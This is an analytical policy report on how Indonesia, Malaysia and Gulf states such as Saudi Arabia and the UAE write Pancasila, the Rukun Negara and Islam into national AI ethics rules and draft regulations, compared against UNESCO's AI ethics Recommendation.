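# How multi-religious states write official value systems into national AI governance

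## What are official value systems, and where can they enter rules for AI?

An official value system is a set of values that a state declares binding on public life. Some are national ideologies with known drafters and dates, such as Indonesia's Pancasila. Others are religions. Saudi Arabia's Basic Law, for example, names the Quran and the traditions of the Prophet Muhammad as the country's constitution. Malaysia has both an ideology and a state religion. Officials in these countries have drawn on their existing values when drafting rules for artificial intelligence (AI), so principles from 1945 or 1970 now appear beside newer ones such as transparency and data protection.

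The main cases are Indonesia and Malaysia in Southeast Asia, and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and their smaller neighbours in the Gulf. China, Russia and Brunei are useful contrasts. In all these countries, people who do not share the official values live under the same rules as those who do. For a company that builds a chatbot, the wording of the values probably matters less than the kind of document that contains them and whether anyone can enforce it.

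### Pancasila and the Rukun Negara

Pancasila ("five principles") and Malaysia's Rukun Negara ("national principles") both begin with God.

| | Pancasila (Indonesia, 1945) | Rukun Negara (Malaysia, 1970) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Belief in the one and only God | Belief in God |
| 2 | Just and civilised humanity | Loyalty to King and Country |
| 3 | The unity of Indonesia | Supremacy of the Constitution |
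| 4 | Democracy guided by wisdom in deliberation among representatives | Rule of Law |
| 5 | Social justice for all Indonesians | Courtesy and Morality |

The Indonesian principles are in the preamble of the constitution, available in English as BPIP's *The 1945 Constitution of the Republic of Indonesia*. The Malaysian wording comes from *Rukun Negara, driver to racial unity* (2020), by the national news agency, Bernama. The two lists have little in common after the first line. Indonesia's other principles describe the kind of state its founders wanted, while Malaysia's mostly describe how a citizen should behave. A developer could at least try to build software that serves social justice, but loyalty to the king is harder to turn into requirements for a language model, apart from a rule against insulting him.

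In its strategic plan for 2025–2029, the state agency that promotes Pancasila, Badan Pembinaan Ideologi Pancasila (BPIP, 2025), traces the ideology to three days in 1945. On 1 June Sukarno, later the first president, presented it to the body preparing for independence as the philosophical foundation of the new state, with belief in God last on his list. On 22 June a Committee of Nine produced a revised version, the Jakarta Charter, which moved belief in God to the top and added an obligation on Muslims to follow Islamic law. In August the drafters struck out this obligation, and on 18 August a further committee agreed on the final text. The remaining phrase, *Ketuhanan Yang Maha Esa*, is an idiom with no agreed English translation, which leaves room for dispute over who may interpret it.

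The first principle also appears in Article 29 of the constitution, which bases the state on belief in the one and only God and guarantees everyone freedom of worship according to their own religion or belief (translation in Department of Information of the Republic of Indonesia, *The 1945 Constitution of the Republic of Indonesia*, 1989). Despite Pancasila's official standing, BPIP's plan cites a 2023 survey by two Indonesian organisations, the Setara Institute and INFID, in which 83.3 percent of senior secondary pupils in several cities said that Pancasila was not permanent and could be replaced.

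Malaysia's king proclaimed the country's principles on 31 August 1970 to foster unity after the race riots of 13 May 1969, as The Star's *Rukun Negara the moral compass of our nation* (2026) recounts. The full declaration, which Malaysiakini has reprinted, lists five aims before the five principles: national unity, democracy, a fair distribution of wealth, a liberal approach to cultural traditions, and a progressive society oriented to modern science and technology. The last two aims are at least as useful as the principles to an official writing about AI, though people usually recite the principles.

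The Rukun Negara is not part of the federal constitution. It creates no offence and no right that a citizen could sue to enforce. Its supporters tend to treat it as a matter of education. One said in a Bernama report that it "remains just words on paper" if people read it without understanding it.

### Islam in three constitutions

Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE all give Islam constitutional standing, but they rank it very differently against other law.

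Malaysia's clause is the mildest. Article 3, as set out in Constitute Project's *Malaysia 1957 (rev. 2007)*, makes Islam "the religion of the Federation" and allows other religions to be practised "in peace and harmony". It also provides that nothing in the article limits any other provision of the constitution. Article 4 makes the constitution the supreme law and voids later legislation that conflicts with it. A Malaysian AI law that invoked Islam would therefore have to comply with the articles on equality and free speech.

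Article 11 of the Malaysian constitution gives every person the right to profess and practise a religion, but it permits laws that restrict the spreading of any religious doctrine among Muslims. There is no matching power to protect followers of other faiths from Muslim preachers. The constitution also ties ethnicity to religion, since Article 160(2) defines a Malay as someone who, among other things, professes Islam. *Islam and Liberal Rights in the Federal Constitution* traces this definition to a colonial land law. The law's official purpose was to preserve Malay farming and ways of life, but in practice it had more to do with containing Chinese business interests and keeping Malays out of rubber production.

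In Saudi Arabia, religion ranks above the constitutional text. Article 7 of the Basic Law of 1992 makes the Quran and the Sunna (the Prophet's traditions) "the ultimate sources of reference for this Law and all laws of the Kingdom", in the translation in Saudipedia's *Basic Law of Governance in Saudi Arabia*. Other articles reflect this, as the full text in Constitute Project's *Saudi Arabia 1992 (rev. 2013)* shows. Courts apply sharia, along with royal regulations that conform to the Quran and the Sunna (Article 48). The state protects human rights "in accordance with Islamic Shari'ah" (Article 26). No article guarantees freedom of worship to followers of other religions.

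The UAE sits between the two. Article 7 of its constitution makes Islam the official religion and sharia "a main source of legislation" (Constitute Project, *United Arab Emirates 1971 (rev. 2009)*). The indefinite article leaves room for other sources. Article 32 guarantees freedom of worship in line with accepted traditions, provided it does not offend public policy or public morals.

### Who lives under these rules

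Indonesia's population passed 290 million in 2026, according to Liputan6's *Penduduk Indonesia Tembus 290 Juta Jiwa* (2026). The latest religious breakdown is for the end of 2025, when the civil registry counted 288.3 million people. A news report on APSN (2026), a website covering Indonesia, put Muslims at 87.15 percent and Christians at 7.37 percent, with Catholics counted separately. *The Number of Indonesian Residents by Religion in the H2 2025* (Muhamad, 2026) gives the same total and rounds the Muslim share to 87 percent. The remaining 12.85 percent is about 37 million people, more than the population of Malaysia.

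Malaysia is more evenly mixed. In its 2020 census, 63.5 percent of the population were Muslim, 18.7 percent Buddhist, 9.1 percent Christian and 6.1 percent Hindu. If officials justify a value by Islam alone, they leave out more than a third of the country, which helps explain the appeal of a first principle that mentions God but no particular faith.

In the Gulf, religious diversity comes largely from foreigners. Saudi Arabia's 2022 census counted about 32 million residents, of whom about 13 million were not Saudi citizens. In the UAE, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population. Figures on religion in the UAE are old and come from outside the government. A US State Department report, reposted in Jewish Virtual Library's *Reports on Religious Freedom*, relies on a Pew Research Center estimate that the population in 2010 was 76.9 percent Muslim, 12.6 percent Christian, 6.6 percent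 Hindu and 2 percent Buddhist.

The constitutions give citizens and foreigners different rights and duties. Article 25 of the UAE constitution makes all persons equal in law, but its ban on distinctions by faith applies to citizens. Article 40 gives foreigners the rights set out in treaties the UAE has joined, while Article 44 requires everyone who lives there to respect public morality. Saudi Arabia's Article 41 is more explicit, requiring foreign residents to show respect for Saudi "social traditions, values and feelings". In both countries, foreign residents of any faith must respect the official values but have little say in what they are.

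### Soft law, binding law and the UNESCO Recommendation

Binding law creates a duty that an authority can enforce, for example with a fine, a prison term or the refusal of a licence. Soft law is official guidance that carries no legal penalty. Indonesia uses both. A ministry's circular letter gives guidance and stands outside the formal hierarchy of laws. The country's draft AI rules take the form of a presidential regulation, which belongs to that hierarchy and ranks below statutes and government regulations. Companies often follow soft law anyway because they expect a binding law later, and a ministry may refuse contracts to firms that ignore its guidelines.

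UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is the best-known soft law in this field, and most of the governments compared here cite it. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it on 23 November 2021 and are to apply it "on a voluntary basis". UNESCO offers them methods for assessing their readiness and the ethical impact of AI systems, but the text contains no sanctions.

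UNESCO's scheme has four values, ten principles and eleven areas of policy. The values are "motivating ideals", such as human dignity or diversity, and the principles turn them into something that policy can use, such as privacy or human oversight. By that standard, most of Pancasila and the Rukun Negara consists of values, despite their names, and someone still has to turn those values into principles.

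A government that wants AI to reflect its own culture can cite several passages of the Recommendation. According to the preamble, AI could "disrupt local and regional ethical standards and values", and neglecting poorer countries in the ethics debate may also mean neglecting their value systems. Later paragraphs call for AI systems with locally relevant content and for research into how particular ethical frameworks apply in particular cultures and how translation software and voice assistants affect the nuances of language. Under paragraph 65, states should take "local customs and religious traditions" into full consideration when making AI policy.

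However, the same paragraph also requires "due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights". Under paragraph 11, any limit on rights needs a lawful basis and must be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. Under paragraph 20, nobody should restrict the scope of people's beliefs, opinions or expressions at any stage in the life of an AI system. UNESCO therefore takes religious tradition into account but ranks it below human rights. Article 26 of the Saudi Basic Law reverses this order by protecting human rights in accordance with sharia.

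A government can still cite both texts, and the Recommendation makes this fairly easy. States are to apply it in conformity with their own "constitutional practice and governing structures" as well as with international law. An official who stresses the domestic part can present almost any national ranking of values as compliance. Paragraph 141 is meant to prevent this by ruling out any reading of the Recommendation as approval of acts contrary to human rights. But no court or regulator exists to apply that paragraph, so a citation of UNESCO is weak evidence about what a national rule requires.

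Companies face a similar difficulty. Under paragraph 120, developers from countries with ethical standards for AI should follow those standards when they export, while respecting the importing country's legislation, standards and practices. For a foreign chatbot in Riyadh, the two sets of rules could require incompatible answers to the same question about religion, and the paragraph offers only international law as a guide for choosing between them.

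### Four places where official values can enter

Legal texts usually open with a **preamble**, which states their authority and reasons before the numbered rules begin. BPIP's strategic plan, which covers targets and funding, opens with "By the grace of the One and Only God" (in Indonesian). Indonesian statutes and presidential regulations include the same phrase, so an AI regulation would too.

Such a line may bind nobody, because it does not require anyone to do anything. A developer cannot violate it, so a regulator cannot fine a developer under it. The same goes for a recital that an AI code is "guided by" Pancasila or the Rukun Negara, if none of the code's numbered provisions applies that value.

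Judges and officials can still use a preamble to settle the meaning of an unclear article. According to the official notes to Indonesia's original constitution, in the Department of Information translation, the articles embody the preamble's ideas. BPIP treats Pancasila as this kind of standard. In 2021 it reviewed 84 statutes and 42 regional regulations and judged that 64 of the statutes and 40 of the regulations were not yet in line with Pancasila's values. But in such cases BPIP can only recommend changes, which leaves the statutes in force. The results also suggest that the standard is open to interpretation. If most of the laws in a sample can fail it, a developer would struggle to know in advance whether a product meets it.

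**Operative principles** are the numbered provisions that set out what someone should do. UNESCO's paragraph 65 is an example, because it names an actor (member states) and an act (making policies that take religious traditions into account). A national text could be more exact, for example by requiring a company to check before release whether its chatbot insults any recognised religion, meaning one with official standing from the state. An outsider could then tell whether the company had complied. Whether non-compliance has consequences depends on the instrument, because the same sentence is advice in a circular letter but can be a legal duty in a regulation.

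Much of the law that governs AI output is general **content law** that never mentions AI. Rules against publishing blasphemy, pornography or insults to the state apply whether a person or a program composed the text. Article 39 of the Saudi Basic Law covers the mass media and "other means of expression", and bans whatever may cause discord or harm the state's security or public image. It was written in 1992, presumably without chatbots in mind, but its wording is broad enough to cover them. In Malaysia, Article 10 of the constitution lets parliament restrict speech in the interest of public order or morality, and prohibit the questioning of certain matters, including the sovereignty of the state rulers.

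Here official values are backed by penalties, which AI ethics codes usually lack, but it is harder to decide whom to punish. Under paragraph 68 of UNESCO's AI ethics recommendation, responsibility must always lie with natural or legal persons. That could mean the company that built the model, the business that put it into an app, or the user who asked the question and posted the answer. Older content laws assume an author or a publisher, and a chatbot's answer may have neither in the usual sense.

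Values can enter a language model at both stages of its training, through the texts and examples that developers choose. The model first learns from a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples to change how it answers. A team in Jakarta, for example, might write several thousand sample answers to questions about religion, each treating Indonesia's faiths with equal courtesy, and fine-tune an existing model on them. No law has to require this, and a government can bring it about by paying for a state-backed model, meaning one that it builds, funds or promotes.

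UNESCO asks states to promote training data that reflect their populations (paragraph 67) and to ensure that the data do not foster prejudice or cultural inequality (paragraph 66). These aims can conflict. A collection of religious texts that matched Indonesia's population would be about 87 percent Muslim, and a model trained on it might know little about Balinese Hinduism. Correcting for that means giving small faiths more than their proportional share of the data. The developer has to make this choice about values, because neither the constitution nor a census determines it.

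The effects of training are harder to see from outside than those of the other three routes. Anyone can read a preamble, and a prosecution leaves a court record. But chatbots sold in Indonesia may answer exactly as they do elsewhere even if a regulation invokes Pancasila, and a company may train a model on local values without any regulation. Finding out whether training has changed a model's answers requires testing them.

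## How does Indonesia apply Pancasila to AI?

In Indonesia's draft AI rules, Pancasila appears mainly in the preamble and puts no duty on anyone. The numbered articles deal with risk, privacy, complaints and reporting, in terms that would suit most countries. The rules were still in preparation at the end of October 2026. Meanwhile, companies are subject to a 2023 circular letter, which carries no penalties, and to general laws on personal data and online content.

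### A strategy and a circular

Indonesia's first national AI policy was the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2020–2045, a planning document that gives developers no legal duties. It came out two years before ChatGPT, and the government now considers its 25-year horizon too long. In Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026), Nezar Patria, the deputy minister of communication and digital affairs, argues that even a ten-year policy might prevent the government from changing its rules quickly enough.

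The ministry, then called the Ministry of Communication and Informatics, addressed AI ethics in Circular Letter 9 of 2023. MT Advisory's *Limiting the Unlimited* (2026), a law firm's note, lists the circular's nine values: inclusivity; humanity and respect for human rights; security and user protection; accessibility and non-discrimination; transparency; credibility and accountability; personal data protection; sustainable development and environmental responsibility; and intellectual property protection.

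None of the nine values mentions Pancasila, God or religion. The value of humanity covers religion indirectly, because it includes people's beliefs. It protects believers of any faith, but it doesn't affirm belief in one God, which is Pancasila's first principle. A chatbot could satisfy the value of humanity without affirming that belief, by treating Muslim, Hindu and Christian users with equal respect.

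According to its legal bureau, the ministry chose a circular, which it cannot enforce, because it wanted to fill a gap in the law quickly and a formal regulation would have taken longer. Nandini, who drafts legislation for the bureau, confirms in *Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial*, an undated set of written answers to a university student, that the circular contains no sanctions and falls outside the legal hierarchy under Law 12 of 2011. The national archives agency, which sets the rules for official documents, treats a circular as a way for an office to pass on instructions. Nandini calls soft law a "regulatory shock absorber" and accepts that it cannot replace binding rules.

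The student had assumed that the circular was about the use of AI in universities, and Nandini pointed out that it was about AI ethics in general. One student's mistake proves little, but this student was interested enough in AI regulation to write to the ministry about it. Companies with less interest may know the circular no better.

### The 2025 white paper and the roadmap

In 2025 the ministry set up a national task force to write an AI roadmap. It had seven working groups, including one on ethics, according to EngageMedia's *Kertas Posisi Masyarakat Sipil* (2025), a position paper by civil society groups. The paper traces the spirit of the roadmap to UNESCO's 2024 assessment of Indonesia's readiness for AI. So UNESCO's approach was part of the work from the start, alongside whatever the drafters took from Pancasila.

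In August 2025 the ministry invited public comment on two documents, a white paper on the roadmap and a concept for ethics guidelines (OECD, *Public Consultation of the White Paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, 2026). The white paper sets priorities for 2025–2029 and puts the 2020 strategy into practice, with ethics and governance among its areas of work, according to the OECD's AI policy database (*White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, 2026). Neither document binds companies.

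The ministry then began turning this material into two presidential regulations, one on the roadmap and one on ethics. Patria said the rules would apply in all institutions, and VOI's *Komdigi Prepares Presidential Decree For More Binding AI Regulations* described them as more binding than the circular.

Pancasila appears in the roadmap draft as a general aim. Fitrianggraeni and Putri, writing for the law firm Anggraeni and Partners, report, citing the draft itself, that the regulation should keep the use of AI "aligned with Pancasila values and national interests". The provisions they describe are practical. Article 9 creates a coordination task force under the minister, with members from other ministries, universities, associations and civil society. Investors would have to include plans for local talent in every strategic investment, and a "Sovereign AI Fund" would help pay for early development.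 A fast-track programme covers food price prediction, tuberculosis screening and hoax detection.

An official could describe cheap tuberculosis screening as social justice, Pancasila's fifth principle, but the label would not change the programme. Hoax detection is different because someone has to decide which claims are false, including claims about religion and national history. The summary does not name a body responsible for judging whether an AI system fits Pancasila. The Pancasila agency, BPIP, might join the task force as one of the "relevant" agencies, but membership would not give it the power to make decisions.

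### What the ethics draft requires

The draft regulation on AI ethics is more important for developers. In a separate note on a version labelled 2025, Fitrianggraeni and Putri locate Pancasila in the "Considering" part of the preamble, which stresses human rights, social justice and respect for human dignity. These themes reflect the last principle of Pancasila, social justice, and arguably the second. The first principle, belief in God, is not among them and would enter only through the customary opening line.

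The ministry's lawyers explain the draft in secular terms. Nandini does not mention Pancasila, and says Indonesia needs the regulation because it has no systematic national guide to AI ethics and because AI brings technical, social, economic, cultural and political risks.

The latest version with a known date is from 27 January 2026. Nusantara Legal Partnership's *Indonesian Ethics On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), available on the legal news site Mondaq, goes through it article by article. Articles 6 and 7 divide uses of AI into three levels of risk, and an appendix gives examples. MT Advisory's note covers the same scheme and adds a few examples.

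| Level | Test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Threatens users' safety and human rights | Real-time face recognition in public without a legal basis; social scoring that decides who gets a service |
| High | Uses specific personal data, or may have a significant impact on rights, safety or essential services | Support for medical diagnosis; credit scoring |
| Low | Little or no threat to rights or public safety | A chatbot that gives an office's opening hours; product recommendations in an online shop |

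None of the examples concerns religion or public morals. The draft's category of "specific personal data" also omits religion, which is odd given that Pancasila's first principle is belief in God. The category covers health, biometric and genetic data, criminal records, children's data and personal finances, plus anything that other laws add. European data protection law includes religious beliefs in its specially protected data. Under the Indonesian draft, a system that sorted job applicants by faith would not count as high-risk merely because it used that information. It could still qualify because of its effect on employment or human rights, so the gap may matter little in practice.

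The draft requires data providers, developers, providers, operators, ministries and ordinary users to follow the nine values taken from the circular. This is the main legal change, since they were only advice in the circular.

MT Advisory reports that companies would also have to adopt safeguards under eight headings. Two of these are closer to official values than anything in the risk levels: "benefit and protection for humans, the environment, and the state" and respect for "intellectual property and culture". Both are in the operative part of the draft, so a ministry could ask a developer how it had complied.

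It is much less clear what the developer should answer. The draft pairs culture with intellectual property, so the drafters may have been thinking of traditional music or batik patterns rather than religious norms. Protecting the state could mean defending government systems against hackers or, on a broader reading, stopping a chatbot from insulting the president. Other laws already punish some of these acts, but the draft adds a general duty with no test for whether a company has met it.

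#### Monitoring and reporting

Article 9 of the draft requires ministries and companies to monitor how well they apply AI ethics. Companies would fill in a self-assessment questionnaire on subjects such as bias, privacy and responsibility for decisions. Users could complain to a ministry, which would pass the complaint on to the company. Ministries would report regularly on their own sectors, such as health or finance, and the results would eventually feed a single monitoring system. The draft does not yet say how that system would work or what data companies would have to submit.

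A company could probably complete the questionnaire without thinking about Pancasila. The topics the law firms list would be familiar to anyone who has worked through a European or American AI checklist.

Article 10 exempts two kinds of AI from monitoring: systems for strategic and sensitive matters of defence and security, and non-commercial testing, development and research. Both must still comply with other laws. The first exemption weakens one of the draft's firmest rules, which treats unlawful face recognition in public spaces as an unacceptable risk. If a security agency ran the cameras and classed the work as sensitive, the monitoring rules would not apply.

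Under Article 11, ministries and companies would have two years after the regulation took effect to prepare. If the president signed it in early 2027, preparations could run until early 2029, the last year of the roadmap. Article 13 would allow, but not require, the communication ministry to set up a National AI Ethics Forum, which would be an obvious place to work out what Pancasila means for a chatbot. Article 12 lists government, industry, academics, civil society and the media as possible partners in applying AI ethics. It does not list religious organisations, though some could take part as civil society.

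#### Sanctions

Nusantara Legal Partnership finds no full licensing or sanctions regime in the draft. MT Advisory agrees that the text sets no express penalties, but its diagram of the complaints procedure has a box marked "Imposition of Sanctions" for cases where a company takes no corrective action. That box is hard to reconcile with the lack of express penalties. Perhaps the drafters meant to refer to penalties in other laws, or to leave the details to a later ministerial rule.

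Under the 2011 law on legislation, only statutes and regional regulations may create criminal penalties. As a presidential regulation, the document could at most add administrative measures such as a formal warning.

For now, the penalties are in the laws on copyright, personal data and electronic information. The last of these, known as the ITE Law, governs what people publish online and, like the blasphemy law, also covers AI output. The government suspended Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, in January 2026 without needing an AI regulation. A foreign developer who wants to avoid trouble in Indonesia would therefore learn more from the content laws than from the ethics draft.

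### Can the five principles guide a developer?

Academics have tried to supply the guidance that the official texts leave out. Gadjah Mada University worked with UNESCO in 2023 on turning the five principles into guidance for AI, and BPIP's journal published another attempt in May 2026. Any such guidance should be specific enough that someone could examine a finished system and find that it had failed to follow it.

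One proposal shows how hard it is to apply Pancasila to AI. In their note on the ethics draft, Fitrianggraeni and Putri write that ministries and their partners are responsible for "integrating social justice and national unity values into AI algorithms", so that the technology does not widen economic or gender gaps. This is probably a scholar's recommendation rather than a binding duty, because they cite a January 2025 journal article on the philosophy of AI ethics, not the draft. An auditor could partly test for social justice, for example by checking whether a credit-scoring system rejects women more often than men with the same income and repayment record, but there is no comparable measurement for national unity.

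The table pairs each of the five principles with its closest match in the draft, although no official text links the principles to particular provisions.

| Principle | Closest match in the draft | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the one and only God | Humanity, which in the circular covers people's beliefs | Treat users' beliefs with respect |
| Just and civilised humanity | Humanity and respect for human rights | Avoid uses that threaten safety or rights |
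| The unity of Indonesia | Protection of the state | Unclear |
| Democracy guided by wisdom in deliberation | Mediation of complaints; the optional ethics forum | Answer complaints and take part in mediation |
| Social justice | Inclusivity; accessibility and non-discrimination | Test for bias and remove barriers to access |

The second and fifth principles are the easiest to apply to AI, but they change little. Nearly every AI code already includes human rights and non-discrimination, so a developer who had never heard of Pancasila would run the same tests. The fourth principle fits better than one might expect. In MT Advisory's diagram, a complaint leads to mediation between the user and the company, which resembles the Indonesian ideal of settling disputes by discussion. But many other countries have similar consumer mediation, so the drafters may not have had Pancasila in mind.

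Pancasila's first principle loses the most meaning when applied to AI, because a statement about God becomes a rule about courtesy to believers. This is probably the only version a company could apply to users of several faiths, and it would also be the easiest for non-religious users to accept.

The third principle, the unity of Indonesia, could affect a chatbot's answers the most, and it is the least defined. A user might ask whether Papua, where a separatist movement has fought the government for decades, should be independent. The third principle suggests that the answer is no, but the draft's value of inclusivity might support including the separatists' arguments. A developer would have to choose between them, and the law firms' summaries describe no order of priority among the values.

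### What civil society and industry have asked for

Civil society groups have generally argued from human rights. The Indonesian edition of their 2025 position paper calls for human rights to be the foundation of AI governance, including the national roadmap. The English edition (Pamungkas, kristin and Desyana, 2025, in *Civil Society Position Paper*) credits many contributors, including a journalists' union, digital rights groups, the magazine Tempo and the Wikimedia Foundation.

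A second round of proposals, in September 2026, concerned the rules the ministry was already drafting to put the ethics regulation into practice. Ramzy M. (2026) wrote *Usulan Perubahan dan atau Penambahan Kelompok Masyarakat Sipil untuk Pelaporan Insiden KA* for the digital rights group SAFEnet, with contributors from other organisations. The paper cites a civil society database of 123 incidents since 2022 in which AI appears to have played a part, affecting 162 people. It quotes the ministry's wording beside its own alternatives, giving a rare view of the language officials are working on.

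The ministry's draft defines AI ethics as a set of moral principles meant to ensure that people develop and use AI responsibly, fairly, transparently and securely, with respect for privacy, with human oversight, and in line with the law. The definition does not mention Pancasila or religion. Official values could still enter through the requirement to follow the law, which includes the rules on blasphemy and insult. Under this definition, a chatbot answer that broke one of those rules would also breach AI ethics.

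The ministry's draft lets users report breaches of AI ethics to a director general or directly to the company. Someone offended by a chatbot's remark about the Prophet could plausibly file such a report. SAFEnet and its partners would instead build the reporting system around "incidents", meaning events that cause loss or violate human rights. Under that definition, a complaint about offence alone would be weaker.

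The paper's alternative definition of AI ethics replaces the ministry's list with "the ethical values that have been set" (in Indonesian), without saying who sets them. The wording is presumably meant to be flexible. A later minister could use it to bring in Pancasila, or a particular reading of it, without changing the definition.

Most of the other proposals concern procedure. Anyone affected by an AI system should be able to report it, even if they never used it. Companies should keep records for five years, acknowledge a report within 24 hours and normally resolve it within 30 days. They should inform the ministry of serious incidents within three days, without waiting for a complaint. People should have a right to human review when an automated decision affects their pay or access to services. Foreign companies outside Indonesia would also have to comply. The cited models are the European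 Union's AI Act and South Korean law. Ramzy M. does not invoke Pancasila for any of these proposals, although the fifth principle would suit several of them.

Industry seems to be concerned about cost and penalties. Korika, a body that brings researchers and companies together on AI, asked the government to be careful with sanctions, according to VOI's *Komdigi Boosts Two AI Presidential Regulations*. Juwita reported in June 2026, in *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*, that large American technology companies were pressuring the government as it finished the drafts. Public statements by Patria, the deputy minister, suggest that officials are receptive to such concerns. In Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026), he wanted the government to map developments first so that regulation would not become "overly burdensome".

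Neither side appears to have emphasized Pancasila. This may be because everyone accepts it in a preamble, where it imposes no obligations. An article requiring chatbots to uphold belief in God would probably have drawn more comment.

### Still unsigned

The regulation has been close to completion for most of 2026. In January, Budiman (2026), an analyst in parliament's research service, listed the roadmap and ethics rules among the government's priorities for the year. By late June the ministry had sent both drafts to the State Secretariat, the office that prepares documents for the president's signature.

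Ministers continued to describe the rules as unfinished. On 6 August, Patria told a conference that the rules would be based on human-centred AI and on obligations that increase with risk. His speech dealt mainly with AI agents that act without waiting for human approval, for instance by starting a payment (Kurniawan, 2026, *Indonesia's AI rules to target risks from autonomous systems*). The government also intended to require developers to consider Indonesia's social and cultural context when they deploy AI.

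That would be the clearest duty on local values in any of these rules. So far it exists only as an official's description, and "consider" is a weak requirement. A company might comply by writing a two-page memo on Indonesian culture and then releasing the same model it sells in Singapore. A requirement to test the model with users from several regions and faiths, and to publish the results, would be much more demanding if the final text included it.

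The minister, Meutya Hafid, emphasized sovereignty. In *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional* (2026), Liputan6 reported on 20 October that the rules were being prepared and that Hafid wanted AI development to remain under Indonesian control. Ten days later Patria issued the statement about regulatory burden, and Antara News described both the roadmap and the ethics guidelines as still being formulated. No report of a presidential signature had appeared by early December. Unless the president signed it without publicity, the ethics regulation was still a draft, and the January 2026 text may have changed since.

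Some critics think a presidential regulation would not be enough. In September, The Jakarta Post's editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) called reliance on executive orders and decrees "fundamentally insufficient" for such a consequential technology. On 17 November, Putra (2026) reported in *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027* that Commission I, the parliamentary committee overseeing communications, had proposed an AI bill for the 2027 legislative programme to catch up with neighbouring countries.

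A statute could include criminal penalties, which a presidential regulation cannot. Legislators could also put Pancasila into a numbered article, where they would have to decide what a developer must do to comply with it. The bill is on the legislative programme but may not pass, and even if it did, the ministry would still need to write rules to implement it.

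## What role do the Rukun Negara and Islam play in Malaysia's AI rules?

In 2024 Malaysia's science ministry published AI guidelines that match the five principles of the Rukun Negara to duties for AI and include a page on Islam. None of Indonesia's AI rules applies Pancasila in as much detail. But the guidelines are voluntary, and the AI Governance Bill, which is meant to follow them, seems to leave both the Rukun Negara and Islam out of its principles. Religion could still enter indirectly, because the bill would count a breach of any written law, including laws on religion, as a harm.

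### The 2024 guidelines

The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation's *National Guidelines on AI Governance & Ethics*, launched on 20 September 2024, set out seven principles: fairness; reliability, safety and control; privacy and security; inclusiveness; transparency; accountability; and the pursuit of human benefit and happiness. The ministry says these align with the principles of UNESCO, the OECD and the European Commission. The seven principles first appeared in a national AI roadmap in August 2022, so they already existed when officials wrote about Malaysian values in 2024.

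The guidelines have separate parts for users, policymakers and developers, and the ministry hopes that each group will adopt the principles voluntarily. If a client has not asked for responsible AI, the ministry advises the contractor to educate the client and try to negotiate suitable clauses into the contract.

Of the seven definitions, only the one for inclusiveness refers to official values. Under it, AI systems should meet national needs "in compliance with the Federal Constitution and National Principles", meaning the Rukun Negara. The ministry gives three ways to follow this principle, none of which requires knowledge of the Rukun Negara: inclusive development techniques, tools that suit vulnerable groups, and diversity among developers and decision makers.

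### How the guidelines use the Rukun Negara

At the launch, Deputy Prime Minister Fadillah Yusof said the development of the guidelines aligned with the Rukun Negara (The Edge Malaysia, 2024). The text supports this and is more specific than his speech. Section 2.6, on "national considerations", presents the Rukun Negara as common ground for all Malaysians and connects its principles to AI.

| Rukun Negara | Paired with | What AI developers and officials should do |
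|---|---|---|
| Belief in God | Fairness | Include diverse religious perspectives; prevent bias based on religious belief |
| Loyalty to King and Country | Transparency | Make AI decisions transparent; uphold the King's role as a symbol of unity; protect national security |
| Supremacy of the Constitution; Rule of Law | No single value | Respect constitutional rights; include diverse perspectives; keep AI under human control |
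| Courtesy and Morality | Human dignity | Respect privacy and dignity; use AI for social good |

When applied to AI, the Rukun Negara's principle of belief in God becomes a rule against religious discrimination, much as Pancasila's first principle requires only courtesy towards believers. Developers can test for this discrimination, for example by checking whether a recruitment tool ranks a Hindu applicant below a Muslim with the same qualifications.

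The rules are unclear about people without a religion. Section 2.6 also warns against discrimination on account of religion "and any other protected characteristics", which presumably protects atheists. But the part for ordinary users describes belief in God as a doctrine for all Malaysians to follow, whatever their religion or culture. The same part calls religion a moral compass and adds that ethics must adapt as social norms change.

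The pairing of loyalty with transparency is difficult to follow. The ministry connects them through the constitution's emphasis on accountability, but in practice they could conflict, and the guidelines do not help a company choose between them. For example, if a user asks a chatbot about a financial dispute involving a royal household, transparency favours a full answer with sources, but a cautious company might think loyalty to the King favours a short one.

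In the guidelines' part for policymakers, all aspects of the seven AI principles, including their definitions and implementation, "must be aligned" with the constitution and the Rukun Negara, and the constitution prevails in any conflict. "Must" is a strong word for a voluntary document. The rule does not settle what happens when an AI principle conflicts with the Rukun Negara but not with the constitution, as in the example of the royal household.

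The published definitions of the seven principles include a request for clarification on "how these additional values will be integrated" and how they will interact with the principles. This looks like a consultation comment on an earlier draft that an editor forgot to delete. (Another stray passage argues that business software companies such as Salesforce cannot control how their customers use AI.) The "additional values" are probably the national ones in section 2.6. If so, at least one reader also seems to have been unsure how those values fit with the principles, and the published text does not answer the question.

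Developers may never read section 2.6, because a later part of the guidelines restates the seven principles for them. That list does not mention the Rukun Negara. The closest it comes is the seventh principle, which asks companies to align the objectives of AI with "societal values".

### The page on Islam

Section 2.6 ends with a page on responsible AI from an Islamic perspective. It describes humans as *khalifah*, or stewards, who answer for how they use the resources God has provided. According to the page, Islam accepts technological progress, including AI, but people need ethical guidance so that the technology does not "transgress Islamic boundaries". The page also supports social justice, less waste, respect for privacy, and human authority over AI. It names autonomous weapons as a moral problem on which Muslims seek religious guidance.

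Most of this adds nothing to a developer's duties, since the seven principles already cover human control and privacy. The page seems intended mainly to reassure Muslims that AI is compatible with their faith. Buddhists, Christians and Hindus have no equivalent page, although more than a third of Malaysians are not Muslim.

The exception is the phrase about Islamic boundaries. It could apply to an image generator that depicts the Prophet, an AI system that sets odds for a betting company, or a chatbot that issues religious rulings. The ministry does not say where the boundaries are or who sets them.

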